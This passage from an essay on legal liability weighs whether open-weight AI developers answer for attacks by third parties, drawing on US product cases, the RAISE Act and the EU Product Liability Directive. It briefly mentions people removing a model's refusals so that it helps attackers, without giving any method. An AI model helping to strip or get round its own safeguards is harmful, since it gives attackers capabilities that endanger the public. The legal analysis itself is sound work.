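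A developer can't necessarily defend itself by showing that most of its competitors don't test either. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), Hand's court held a tugboat owner liable for barges lost in a storm because its two tugs lacked working radios that would have warned them, even though few tugs carried radios at the time. Ignorance of a danger isn't always a defence either. In *Borel v. Fibreboard* (1973), a federal appeals court held that asbestos manufacturers must have an expert's knowledge of their products and test them in proportion to the danger. A victim's lawyer could cite OpenAI's tests of gpt-oss, or the versions without refusals that the Apertus team made, to show what a careful open-weight developer could have done.

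### Misuse and modification by others

Causation is probably harder for a victim to prove, because someone else committed the attack, possibly with a copy that a third person had modified. Courts traditionally hesitate to hold a company liable for a stranger's deliberate crime, except when the risk of that crime is what made the company's conduct careless, as when a hotel fails to repair the lock on a guest's door. A developer whose own tests had shown that its model could help attackers would struggle to argue that an attack was unforeseeable.

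Two New York cases about industrial machines closely resemble the problem of safeguards being removed from open-weight models. In *Robinson v. Reed-Prentice* (1980), a moulding machine injured a worker after his employer cut a hole in its safety gate. The state's highest court ruled for the manufacturer, despite evidence that the company knew of the alteration, because the machine had been safe when it left the factory. In *Liriano v. Hobart* (1998), which involved a meat grinder whose guard had been removed, the same court held that a manufacturer can still be liable for failing to warn about the danger of removing a guard.

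An open-weight developer would rely on *Robinson*, and the RAISE Act expressly preserves a large developer's right to argue that somebody else was responsible. But the analogy is imperfect because the capability was in the weights before anyone removed the model's refusals, so a court might decide that the model was never safe. The warning that *Liriano* calls for would also help little, since the person removing the refusals usually wants the result and the victim never sees the model card.

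Licence disclaimers probably protect developers less than they seem to. The MIT licence that DeepSeek usually uses offers the software "as is" and disclaims all liability. That may stop a business from suing after it downloads a faulty model, but someone who falls ill in an outbreak the model helped cause never accepted the licence. A licence can also ban harmful use, which lets the developer say that the attacker broke the terms but doesn't show that the developer took reasonable care before release.

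### Europe's Product Liability Directive

The EU's new Product Liability Directive applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026 and treats software, including AI, as a product. A victim must prove that the product was defective and caused the harm, but not that anyone was careless. Only individuals can claim compensation, for death, injury, and damage to private property and data, so a hospital couldn't claim if an attacker shut down its systems. Contracts and licences can't exclude this liability.

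The directive exempts free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. A university that gives away a model for research would probably qualify. It is much less clear whether DeepSeek or Mistral would. They publish weights partly to attract paying customers, which could make the release commercial, but the directive's main example of commercial supply is providing software for a price or for personal data. A developer that keeps its training code and data private might also have to show that open weights count as open-source software. If a company builds an exempt model into a product it sells, someone harmed by a defect in the model can sue that company, which gives the company a reason to ask for tests or run its own.

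Even a developer outside the exemption has several defences. The victim must show that the model lacked the safety people are entitled to expect, and a court might not call a model defective because a criminal found it useful. Anyone who substantially modifies a product becomes responsible as its manufacturer. A company that hosts its model also stays responsible for defects caused by later updates under its control. An open-weight developer has little control after release, so the directive exposes it to less liability in this respect. However, a victim can still recover in full from the developer if a defect and a third party's attack together caused the harm.

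The directive gives little protection to a developer that chose not to test. A manufacturer can escape liability if the scientific knowledge of the time could not have revealed the defect, but not merely because it was unaware of the defect. A court can also order a developer to hand over relevant evidence, and must presume the product defective if the developer refuses.

### Whether a completed test or a missing one is more dangerous

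A developer is in the worst position in court if it ran a test, got an alarming result and released the model unchanged. In *Grimshaw v. Ford Motor Company* (1981), the evidence included Ford's own crash tests, which had shown that the Pinto's fuel tank was vulnerable in rear collisions. The appeals court upheld $3.5 million in punitive damages on top of compensation. Because of that case, a lawyer for an open-weight developer might well prefer that nobody write down how much the model can help with a virus.

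That advice only makes sense for a developer that would release the model whatever the result. A developer that withholds or fixes a dangerous model faces no such case, and if it skips serious testing, it gives up the chance of a reassuring result, which would be among the best evidence of care it could have. If staff messages show that managers suspected a danger and avoided checking, a jury may regard that as little better than knowing.

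In the worked example, an open developer no longer benefits from ignorance once it expects to bear more than 1% of the harm if it hasn't tested, or $10 million of a $1 billion disaster. A developer willing to act on the result therefore faces more legal risk from not testing than from testing, provided there is a reasonable chance that investigators trace the attack to its model and a court accepts the claim. A developer unwilling to act on the result faces more legal risk if it tests.

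No court appears to have decided whether the developer of an open-weight language model is liable for an attack that a stranger carried out with a modified copy. The best-known American lawsuits over chatbots concern hosted services and harm to their own users. In 2025 a federal judge in Florida let product-liability claims proceed against Character.AI over a teenager's suicide, but the parties agreed to settle in January 2026, before trial. Developers and their lawyers therefore have to estimate the risk from cases about other products, such as asbestos, cars and meat grinders.
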